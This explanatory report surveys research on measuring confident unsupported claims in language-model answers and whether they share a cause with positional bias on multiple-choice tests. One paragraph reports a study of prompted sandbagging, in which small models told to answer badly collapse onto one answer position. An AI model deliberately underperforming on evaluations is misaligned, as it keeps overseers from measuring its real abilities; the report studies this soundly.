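# Measuring Confident but Unsupported Claims in Free-Text Answers from Language Models

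## What a confident unsupported claim is

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Their answers usually read well and are often right, but sometimes a model states something confidently when nothing supports it. On multiple-choice tests, a model without an answer may make a different error by favouring a particular letter or position in the list. Researchers disagree about whether the two errors have the same cause. They also disagree about what to call the first one, so anyone who wants to count such statements has to decide exactly what to count.

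Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. The paper's opening diagram includes a real body with those initials, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots abstained (declined to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know").

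Claude's expansion does not fit the letters of the abbreviation. ChatGPT began by saying that the abbreviation can mean different things in different contexts, which expresses uncertainty about which meaning the user wants but not about whether the meaning it gave exists. Kalai and colleagues ran the question on 11 November 2025, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's "DeepThink" mode. Their test of one question on three chatbots illustrates the error but does not measure how often it happens.

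### How a model arrives at an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English a token comes to roughly three-quarters of a word, according to Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

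P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Picking a token according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. At higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. The 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the preprint, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

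Sampling always returns an answer, even when a model spreads its probability almost evenly over 365 dates. Because the reader sees the chosen date without its probability, it looks as definite as a date to which the model had given 99%.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, points out that this text has no "true" or "false" labels, only examples of fluent language. Later training, often based on people's ratings of answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Many assistants can also search the web or run code. These tools help, but Sharpton and colleagues warn that a model can retrieve a source and still misread it. There is a separate dispute about why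 models still guess after all this, and one side blames the way tests award points.

### Four properties to keep apart

The PGGB answers are fluent, unsupported, assured and false. These properties often occur together, so a researcher can easily measure one and report it as another.

**Fluency** is how natural and well-formed the text is. It is nearly useless for detecting unsupported claims. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, observe that current models are "fluent by default", so almost all their output passes a test of surface plausibility.

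**Support** is a relation between a claim and some chosen evidence. A claim here means one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. It is supported if the evidence confirms it, so the same claim can be supported by one set of evidence and not by another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone checking summaries against their sources would mark this answer wrong because it contradicts the passage, while someone checking general knowledge would mark it right. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify its "reference world", meaning the facts that answers are checked against, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

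**Confidence** can be expressed or internal. Expressed confidence is the certainty a reader sees, either as a stated number or in the wording. Internal confidence is certainty that a researcher estimates from the model's probabilities, from its activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes) or from agreement across repeated answers. The two can differ, as in Kalai's three birthdays, where each answer was a bare date with no hedge but no two answers agreed. For expressed confidence, Kim and colleagues count a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, so a flat declarative sentence counts even without a phrase like "of course".

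**Accuracy** is agreement with the facts, whatever the evidence at hand and whatever the tone.

An invented example shows how these differ. A town library opened in 1931. Edith Marsh designed it, it has always had a single storey, and nobody held an opening ceremony. A user gives a chatbot a leaflet that contains only the library's opening year, misprinted as 1913, and its opening hours, then asks for a short history of the building.

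| Claim in the answer | Does the leaflet support it? | Expressed confidence | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opened in 1913." | Yes | High | No: the source is wrong |
| "Edith Marsh designed it." | No | High | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have had a second floor at first." | No | Low | No |
| "The mayor opened it before a crowd of 400." | No | High | No |

All four sentences are fluent, and only the hedge in the third gives the reader any reason to check. Because "may have had" is hard to prove false, Liu and colleagues insist that a grader should not treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". In practice, a grader should judge the statement without the hedge and record the hedge separately.

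A confident unsupported claim is one that the chosen evidence does not support and that the answer states without a hedge. The claims about the architect and the mayor both qualify, because the leaflet gave the chatbot no basis for either. Naming Marsh as the architect counts even though it is correct. If only false claims counted, a model could improve its score by guessing luckily, while still going beyond its evidence as often as before. Many definitions are narrower and would leave out the architect. OpenAI's, for instance, covers only plausible statements that are false. The wider definition has the drawback of including harmless background knowledge, such as a summary's correct statement that Paris is in France when the source never mentions it. How much that matters depends on what the evidence was for, which is another reason to specify it.

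Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted also cause problems. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model gives the population of the fictional country of Freedonia as two million, and the retrieved document has no information about it. They grade that claim "unknown". Their definition of hallucination requires at least one false claim, so an answer made up entirely of unknown claims would not count as a hallucination, even though it would fail a test of support.

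### One letter or many claims

On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is one of k letters. A researcher can tally the answers by letter without reading the questions. A lopsided tally can be a first hint of positional error, which is when the model chooses a wrong answer for its letter or place in the list rather than its content. But if C is correct more often than the other letters, a good model will also choose C more often. The researcher has to reorder the options and check whether the choice stays with the letter to tell these cases apart.

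The usual summary of such a tally is response-position entropy. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of answers that fall on each position, then

response-position entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The result runs from 0, when every answer falls on one position, to 1, when the answers spread evenly. With four options, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives about 0.68. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, computed it for two small models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,000 questions with ten options each. When the models answered normally, the values were 0.971 and 0.983, close to an even spread, but the models got only 38.4% and 40.8% of the questions right. A high value therefore rules out a heavy lean towards one letter but gives very little information about accuracy.

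Multiple choice also has a baseline. A uniform random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model's own blind guess is the distribution of answers it falls back on when the question contains nothing it can use. That distribution may be even or uneven, but it always covers the same k letters. The standard format also requires an answer; Kalai and colleagues define pure multiple choice as having exactly one correct response and no abstention. Some tests do offer "I don't know" as an option, which can be counted like any other letter.

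In free-text generation, the model answers in its own words, so there are no listed options or option positions. The chance of a lucky guess is 1 in 365 for a birthday, but nobody can calculate it for the meaning of PGGB. The model may also abstain, so there are at least three outcomes to record: right, wrong and no answer. A single answer can also contain several claims that need separate verdicts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response saying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won that prize, so the first claim is false, but the description of the novels is true. A grader would record one error when scoring the whole answer, or one error out of two when scoring each claim.

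Even deciding whether two free-text answers are the same takes judgement. Multiple-choice answers match if they have the same letter, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built software to group answers by meaning, but it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups as answers to a question about when a television service had launched. They had to split longer texts into separate claims first. Biographies of 21 people yielded 150 factual claims, each of which needed its own true-or-false label.

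A positional error, such as a lean towards option C, therefore has no direct counterpart in prose, because a prose answer has no lettered options. If that error is connected to an invented investment fund in a free-text answer, the two must share a cause found in both formats, such as the same missing knowledge. Finding both errors in the same model would not be enough to establish a shared cause.

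### Why "hallucination" is a poor unit of measurement

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. Machine translation researchers borrowed the word for translations unrelated to the source text, and summarization researchers used it for any passage the source did not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) still described it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". As people began asking chatbots questions without providing a source, the word increasingly came to mean factual error. The architect in the library example is a hallucination by the older standard but not by OpenAI's.

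Researchers still do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a review of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites a philosophical objection to the metaphor, which is that models are indifferent to truth and so do not misperceive anything. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work, which is a large gap even for a small survey. A headline figure such as "40% fewer hallucinations" could therefore mean fewer false claims, fewer departures from a source, or more hedging.

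Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation", but it also has several meanings. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, applies it to confidently presented false content, and also to output that strays from the prompt or contradicts itself. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use it for fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually wrong. Farquhar and colleagues use it much more narrowly, for answers that are wrong and also change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Yarin Gal is a co-author of that paper and of one by Kim and colleagues, which reserves the word for almost the opposite case, an answer that stays wrong and unhedged under every rephrasing and sampling setting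 they try. That definition excludes the sotorasib error, because the model sometimes answers correctly.

The rest of this report uses "unsupported claim", which is a safer term than "hallucination" or "confabulation". Those two terms appear only where a source uses them, with that source's definition.

Researchers disagree about whether positional errors and confident unsupported claims share a cause. Some attribute positional errors to the multiple-choice format itself, which would make them a poor guide to errors in free text. Others see both errors as guesses that models make when they lack knowledge. A third view is that models often have usable signs of uncertainty but fail to express them. It is also unclear how to measure confident unsupported claims in free text, because there are no answer letters to count, and support, confidence and accuracy each need a separate test.

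## The view that positional errors come from the multiple-choice format

A multiple-choice question requires a model to work out which option is right and then produce the letter for that option. Free-text generation requires only the first step. Some researchers attribute positional errors to the second step or to the list of options itself. On this view, if a model invents a mayor while writing a short history of a library, the error must have another cause.

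The best evidence for this view is that researchers can strengthen or weaken the positional bias by changing only the labels and order of the options, which leaves the question and the model's knowledge of it the same.

### From the chosen option to its letter

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), by Joshua Robinson and David Wingate, named the second task "symbol binding". In a simple example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow as option A. The model must arrive at "yellow" and then map it to "A". Robinson and Wingate measured binding by reordering the options. Four options allow 24 orders, and a model that binds well should choose the same text in all of them. Worked examples in the prompt improved binding. They thought that training on code helped too, because programs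 constantly look up items by a label.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the two tasks inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's activations. Probes could predict which option the model would choose just after the last option, but could predict its letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. To test whether the early signal actually encoded the letter, they reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. The early signal stayed with the chosen text, and the late signal followed the new letter.

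A model could therefore choose the right option but give the wrong letter. Wong and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or test for position bias. But *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes this error in small models, for example answering "C. bank" when "bank" was option B.

Binding failures alone would scatter errors across the letters, so a consistent lean toward particular letters needs another explanation. There are two main candidates. The model may have a **letter prior**, which gives some letter tokens more probability than others before the options' content has any effect, or a **place preference**, such as favouring whichever option comes first. The two are hard to separate on an ordinary test because A always comes first.

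### Measuring the lean

Two hypothetical models show what each measure can detect. Both take a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Each reliably answers 60% of the questions correctly. On the other 40%, the first model always chooses A, while the second spreads its guesses evenly over the four letters.

| Measure | Always guesses A | Guesses evenly |
|---|---|---|
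| Accuracy when the right answer is at A | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy when it is at B, C or D | 60% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Share of all answers that fall on A | 55% | 25% |
| Response-position entropy (H/log k) | 0.85 | 1 |

Accuracy by position of the correct answer separates the two models most clearly, with a gap of 40 points for the first model and none for the second. Response-position entropy also shows the difference, but less sharply. Overall accuracy does not separate the models at all.

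A permutation test adds information about individual questions by asking each one several times with the options in different orders. The first model picks the correct option wherever it appears on the 60% of questions it knows, and always picks A on the rest. Its overall accuracy would again be 70% in every order that spreads the correct answers evenly across the letters, so equal scores before and after a shuffle do not rule out a bias toward one letter.

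Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) brought wide attention to the problem with *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to look for the option orders that would give each model its highest and lowest scores. On a logical deduction test, the two scores differed by 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT.

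These figures show how much order can matter, but they are a poor measure of positional error. A model that made a new random guess for each order would have a gap close to 100 points without preferring any position, because it would answer almost every question correctly in at least one order and incorrectly in another. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected a mixture of causes, with a preference for certain positions deciding the answer when a model is unsure between its top choices. The rival view, that positional errors are guesses made without knowledge, builds on that idea.

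In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every right answer to A, then to B, and so on. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, llama-30B scored 68.2% with the right answers at A and 41.2% with them at D. Its ordinary score was 53.1%. GPT-3.5 did best with them at C, scoring 74.2%, and worst at D, scoring 60.9%.

Zheng and colleagues also counted the letters chosen on 1,000 questions with 250 right answers at each position. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. The response-position entropy is about 0.97, close to the value of 1 for a perfectly even spread. Yet moving the right answers from A to D lowered the same model's score by 27 points, so a researcher who relied on entropy alone would have missed most of this effect.

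### Letters or places

Zheng and colleagues changed the labels to separate the letter prior from place preference. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Then they removed the letters and had the model choose an option's text directly. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the letter prior was the main cause of the bias.

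The result was less consistent across all 20 models in the study. Llama-30B and two other large models still had a strong bias when the options had no letters. In two Llama-2 models, the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests, perhaps because preferences for certain letters and certain positions had been partly offsetting each other.

Later work gives position a larger role. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models saw the options for 400 legal questions but not the questions themselves. Their preferences depended more on an option's position than on its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 candidates. Most models' choices clustered near the front of the list even when the numbering was reversed, which a preference for certain labels cannot explain.

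Either mechanism would confine positional errors to the multiple-choice format, but this is less certain for place preference, because almost any prompt has a beginning, a middle and an end, so the same preference could appear there too.

### Estimating the lean and removing it

Zheng and colleagues' correction method, PriDe, treats each observed probability as a product of two parts:

observed(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(text at that letter)

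PriDe separates the model's prior for each option letter from its belief about each answer text by rotating the texts through the letters, so that each text appears once at each letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's observed probability over the rotations. Belief contributes the same amount to each letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the prior.

Suppose a model believes that answer X has a 60% chance of being correct and answer Y has a 40% chance. It also has a prior of 70% for option A and 30% for option B. When X is option A, the observed probabilities are about 78% for A and 22% for B. When X is option B, they are about 61% for A and 39% for B. The model chooses A both times, so in the second case it answers Y, which it believes is less likely to be correct.

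A researcher sees only the observed probabilities and has to recover the prior from them. Averaging their logarithms across the two orders is the same as taking a geometric mean, which is √(0.78 × 0.61) ≈ 0.69 for A and √(0.22 × 0.39) ≈ 0.29 for B. Scaling these to add up to one recovers the prior of 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Dividing the second order's probabilities by the prior gives 0.61/0.70 ≈ 0.87 for A and 0.39/0.30 = 1.30 for B, or 40% and 60% after scaling. B now has the higher probability, so the model's answer is X in both orders.

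Rotating the options in every question would multiply the computation a test needs by the number of options. PriDe rotates them for only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and uses the sample's average prior for the rest, without using the right answers. This works because a model's bias is fairly similar from one subject to another, though Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of the same family.

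PriDe assumes that the order of the options does not affect the model's belief. It also does not distinguish a prior for certain letters from a preference for certain positions, since the letters stay in their usual positions while the answer texts rotate. The answers it changed were mostly ones in which the model already had low confidence. This suggests that the prior matters most where the model's knowledge is weak, which makes it harder to attribute positional errors to the format alone.

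Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tried to measure the blind guess directly. They sent a model thousands of prompts that told it to choose an option but had no real question, only randomly generated letters as options. The share of choices at each position is the model's estimated lean, p₁ to pₙ. SCOPE then places the right answers more often where the model rarely goes:

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

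If a model's lean toward the four answer positions is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the right answer appears in those positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that followed its lean and ignored the question would then be right 19.2% of the time. Jeong and colleagues prove that this figure can never exceed 1/n, which is 25% for four options.

In a preliminary test, Jeong and colleagues put the right answers to MMLU questions only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku disfavoured, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They attribute the drop to the removal of lucky guesses. Some of it may instead have occurred because positional bias can also outweigh a model's partial knowledge of the right answer.

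SCOPE also assumes that a model has one blind guess, which it carries from empty prompts to real questions. Cacioli's results for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B indicate that the guess depends on what else is in the prompt. The models always chose E when asked for a random letter, and always chose I when the prompt contained only the answer format. When given a nonsense question with real options, they spread their answers almost evenly.

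Some small models also favor one answer position when a prompt tells them to answer badly. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, found that response-position entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 in one of three small models, and rotating the options hardly changed the pattern. That model scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. In the study of two Llama models, 99.9% of answers were at one position in the most extreme case. In milder cases, with between half and three-quarters of answers at one position, the models still did better on easy questions than on hard ones, so favoring a position does not prove that a model ignored the content. Cacioli tested only multiple-choice questions, not free-text answers.

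### How strong the lean is in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. The table shows the gap in accuracy points between each model's best and worst position. All figures are for models with long-reasoning mode switched off.

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five examples | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
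|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models and models that reason step by step before answering generally have smaller gaps. In 2023, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did little for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues describe models that write out long reasoning as "nearly immune". But GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which is larger than Qwen3-1.7B's, so a strong model can still have the problem in some languages.

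Two other studies from 2026 found very little bias. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the entrance test for American law schools, in the original order and then shuffled. GPT-5's score went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and Claude Opus 4's went from 97.9% to 98.0%.

A model that gets 98% of the questions right rarely has to guess, so the two small models in the study, which scored about 57% and 63%, are more informative. Shuffling the options changed whether they were right on 25–30% of the questions, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. Equal accuracy alone would not rule out a preference for certain positions, but Ku also found no significant departure from an even spread of letters in the models' answers.

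*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples could bias models toward one answer position. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro were shown three example questions with the right answer always at B, then asked medical questions. When the right answer was somewhere else, the models wrongly chose B only 1–2% of the time. The test was small, with 100 questions and three examples, and it shows only that this particular cue rarely swayed these models. They may still have a positional bias of their own.

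GPT-5 also took the PGGB test, where it invented a meaning for the abbreviation. A model can evidently make confident unsupported claims without favoring an answer position on a multiple-choice test, as one would expect if positional errors come from the format. But the comparison is loose, because an LSAT question contains most of what a model needs to answer it, while the PGGB question depends entirely on what the model already knows.

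### Where the lean persists

Even strong models still show small position biases. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents models with crisis scenarios and five possible responses in random order, none of which counts as correct. Across 29,580 answers in the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first response 22.1% of the time, against an expected 20%. Chance is not a plausible explanation with that many answers, but a two-point bias would hardly affect most test scores.

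*ABCD* (2026) reports a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. Many models scored highest with the options in their published order and lost accuracy after even minor changes. The paper attributes this to positional bias, but models may also have seen the published test during training, which would help them most in the original order. Cacioli rotated the options of 2,000 questions from the same test, and the accuracy of three small models changed by less than one point. But rotation changes the order less than a full shuffle does, because most options keep the same neighbours.

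Recent models show the clearest positional bias when they write the questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models, and five that also handle images, to write multiple-choice questions and mark the correct option. Gemini models tended to put the right answer at B or C, Llama models at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B. Nearly all of them underused D. When the options had no letters, the right answers moved towards first place, so the letters had been weakening a preference for the front of the list. Asking for an even spread of positions worked well for the stronger models and poorly for the smaller ones.

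Positional preference also shapes the result when a model writes multiple-choice questions itself. Tang and colleagues could even partly predict the position of the right answer from the model's activations while it was still writing the question, before any options existed. These findings still favour the format view, for two reasons. The preference affects where the model puts an answer and is not evidence of whether the answer has any support. A lack of knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the model chooses the question and supplies the answer itself.

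Another experiment by Li and colleagues is harder for the format view to explain, because the models had no answer options. The researchers gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around. Accuracy on English questions still varied by 2.1 to 6.8 points with the document's position. Most models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. On multiple-choice questions, they generally did best when the right answer came first, so the two effects may have different causes. Still, the order of the material in a prompt can affect an answer without any letters or options. Li and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, but did not check whether the wrong ones were confident claims that the documents did not support.

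### What should happen without the options

If the multiple-choice format causes positional errors, they should disappear when the options are removed. This is partly true by definition, since a model can't favor an option's position when there are no options. More usefully, the view also implies that a model's positional bias on multiple-choice tests should not predict how often it makes unsupported claims in free text, and that correcting the bias should not make those claims less frequent. A model that knows an answer but picks the wrong option because it favors a certain letter should give the right answer in its own words.

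The last prediction already has a partial test. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for GPT-3.5, the lean nearly vanished, but accuracy on MMLU went from 67.2% to 66.7%. If the letters had often kept the model from choosing answers it knew, accuracy should have risen. Instead, they seem to have mainly affected which questions the model got wrong. The model still saw the options, however, so this was not free-text generation. A proper test must ask the same model the same questions with and without a list of options.

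## The view that both errors are guesses made without knowledge

When Zheng and colleagues corrected for letter priors, most of the answers that changed were ones in which the model already had low confidence. The format view does not readily explain this, but the main rival view attributes it to missing knowledge. A model that cannot tell which answer is right still has to produce something, so it falls back on the kind of answer that was common in its training. This is a letter on a multiple-choice test, and a name, a date or a whole plausible sentence in free text.

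Suppose a user asks when a small-town library opened, and the model has no information about it. Given four options, the model might choose B. Without options, it might answer "1908", because many libraries opened around then. Neither answer depends on anything about this library. If both errors arise this way, either teaching the model the opening year or teaching it to abstain should remove both.

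### Planting a blind guess

The best evidence for this view comes from researchers who chose a model's fallback themselves and then looked for it in the model's answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

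Training reduces a model's loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the target answer. If a question is familiar, pretraining has already left useful associations between the question and its answer, and fine-tuning can build on them. If it is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. The model can still reduce its average loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question. The best it can do this way is the blind guess:

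blind guess = the distribution P that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples, where P is the same for every question

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the target, and the P that minimizes its average matches how often each answer occurs. Suppose half the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C. A model that gives each of four letters 25% has a loss of log 4 ≈ 1.39 per example. A model that gives B and C 50% each halves the loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69 without learning the answer to any question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would return to this distribution whenever it was given an unfamiliar question after training.

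They tested this on MMLU by fine-tuning two versions of the model. For the first, the target letters were spread evenly over A to D. For the second, they were spread evenly on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones they were half B and half C. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's probabilities moved toward an even spread and the second's moved toward half B and half C. A model whose probabilities fully matched these spreads would have a response-position entropy of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

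Both versions used the same question format, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. But the researchers deliberately introduced this lean, so their result does not show where the leans of ordinary models come from. They also defined "unfamiliar" loosely, including any question for which the pretrained model gave the right answer less than about 70% probability, so the model partly knew the answers to many of these questions.

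The same researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They fine-tuned three versions:

| Target answers in training | Answers to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | Increasingly wrong |
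| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture that did not change with familiarity |

Almost any theory would predict the first row, since models make more mistakes on harder questions. The other two rows are more informative. "I don't know" appeared equally often in both versions' training data, but only the version trained to give it on unfamiliar questions learned to use it there. The fallback therefore depends on which answers accompany the unfamiliar examples, not just on how common an answer is overall.

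### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its answers and penalising others. Here the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then averages

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

One scheme also deducted 3 points for abstaining, which made guessing the better choice, while the other had no penalty for abstaining, which made guessing the worse one. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme guessed more often and models trained under the second abstained more often.

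In free text, a guess may have only a tiny chance of being right. If that chance is p, the guess earns 5p − 3 on average. The first scheme gives −3 for abstaining, so even a wild guess at a name is worth making if p is above zero. Under the second scheme, guessing is worthwhile only if p is above 60%. On TriviaQA, the two schemes produced the same split between guessing and abstaining as on MMLU. Many ordinary benchmarks resemble the first scheme because they give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

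These runs come closest to testing a common cause in both formats, since the same change in rewards had the same effect in each. However, the researchers trained separate models for the two tests. They also started from models that already abstained about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, so the training only had to teach them when to abstain.

The approach also worked for longer answers. After standard fine-tuning on opening sentences from Wikipedia, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true, according to an automated fact-checker. Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that predicts how accurate an answer is. Reward models also guess when they score unfamiliar material. One that had seen mostly low scores on such material gave low scores to unfamiliar claims, and training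 with it raised the share of true facts to 64% in biographies and 80% in plot summaries. Training with an ordinary reward model, which tended to overrate unfamiliar claims, raised the shares to 53% and 54%.

The model with standard fine-tuning, when asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and closer to the truth, though the show was not a series of films.

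### What models fall back on in prose

Researchers can find a fallback without planting one. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked several families of open models for facts that the models could not know. One prompt began a numbered list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist the researchers had made up, so no title could be right.

The Pythia models allow a comparison by size because they come in eight sizes and all had the same training data. Those with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) often repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers. Larger models repeated themselves less, but their share of invented answers rose above 30%. No model of any size abstained. All the models lacked knowledge equally, since there was nothing to know, but the larger ones were better at writing something plausible. That would explain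 why a strong model makes a fluent false claim when it lacks knowledge.

The prompt partly forced this result. A list headed "The following 25 manga" leaves a model little room to state that the artist does not exist. But when Ivgi and colleagues removed the fixed length and included examples of abstaining, models still invented answers. Training models to follow instructions generally made invention more common. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its instruction-trained version more often stopped early or changed the subject.

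### Errors that missing knowledge does not explain

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) complicates the account of fine-tuning by examining questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and got wrong afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on a mixture of 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy did not fall in this way when the training set contained only known facts.

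Kaplan and colleagues tested the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge, in which case the kind of new fact should not matter much. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had these names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. At a smaller scale, the fall grew steadily with how closely the model's internal representation of the invented places resembled that of real cities. The researchers concluded that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones.

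This is evidence that a general habit of guessing did not cause that forgetting, but it does not refute the blind-guess explanation. Kang and colleagues studied questions whose answers the model never knew and could not easily learn. In the experiment with invented places, the model learned every new fact, so it no longer had to guess blindly about them. The result does show that a confident false answer can come from damaged knowledge as well as absent knowledge.

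Models also give some wrong answers when they seem to have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) separates these errors from those where the model lacks the knowledge. Some of its prompts merely ask for help with "some tricky question". Guessing without knowledge cannot fully explain errors made when the model has the correct knowledge.

A blind guess also does not imply high internal confidence. A model with no information about a person's birthday that follows the frequencies in its training data will spread its probability over many dates. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) compares a model's loss on people who were absent from the training data with the loss from guessing this way. If the model's loss is higher, it has put too much probability on particular wrong answers. Blind guessing can explain why a model answers at all, but this extra confidence needs another explanation.

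### From judging answers to generating them

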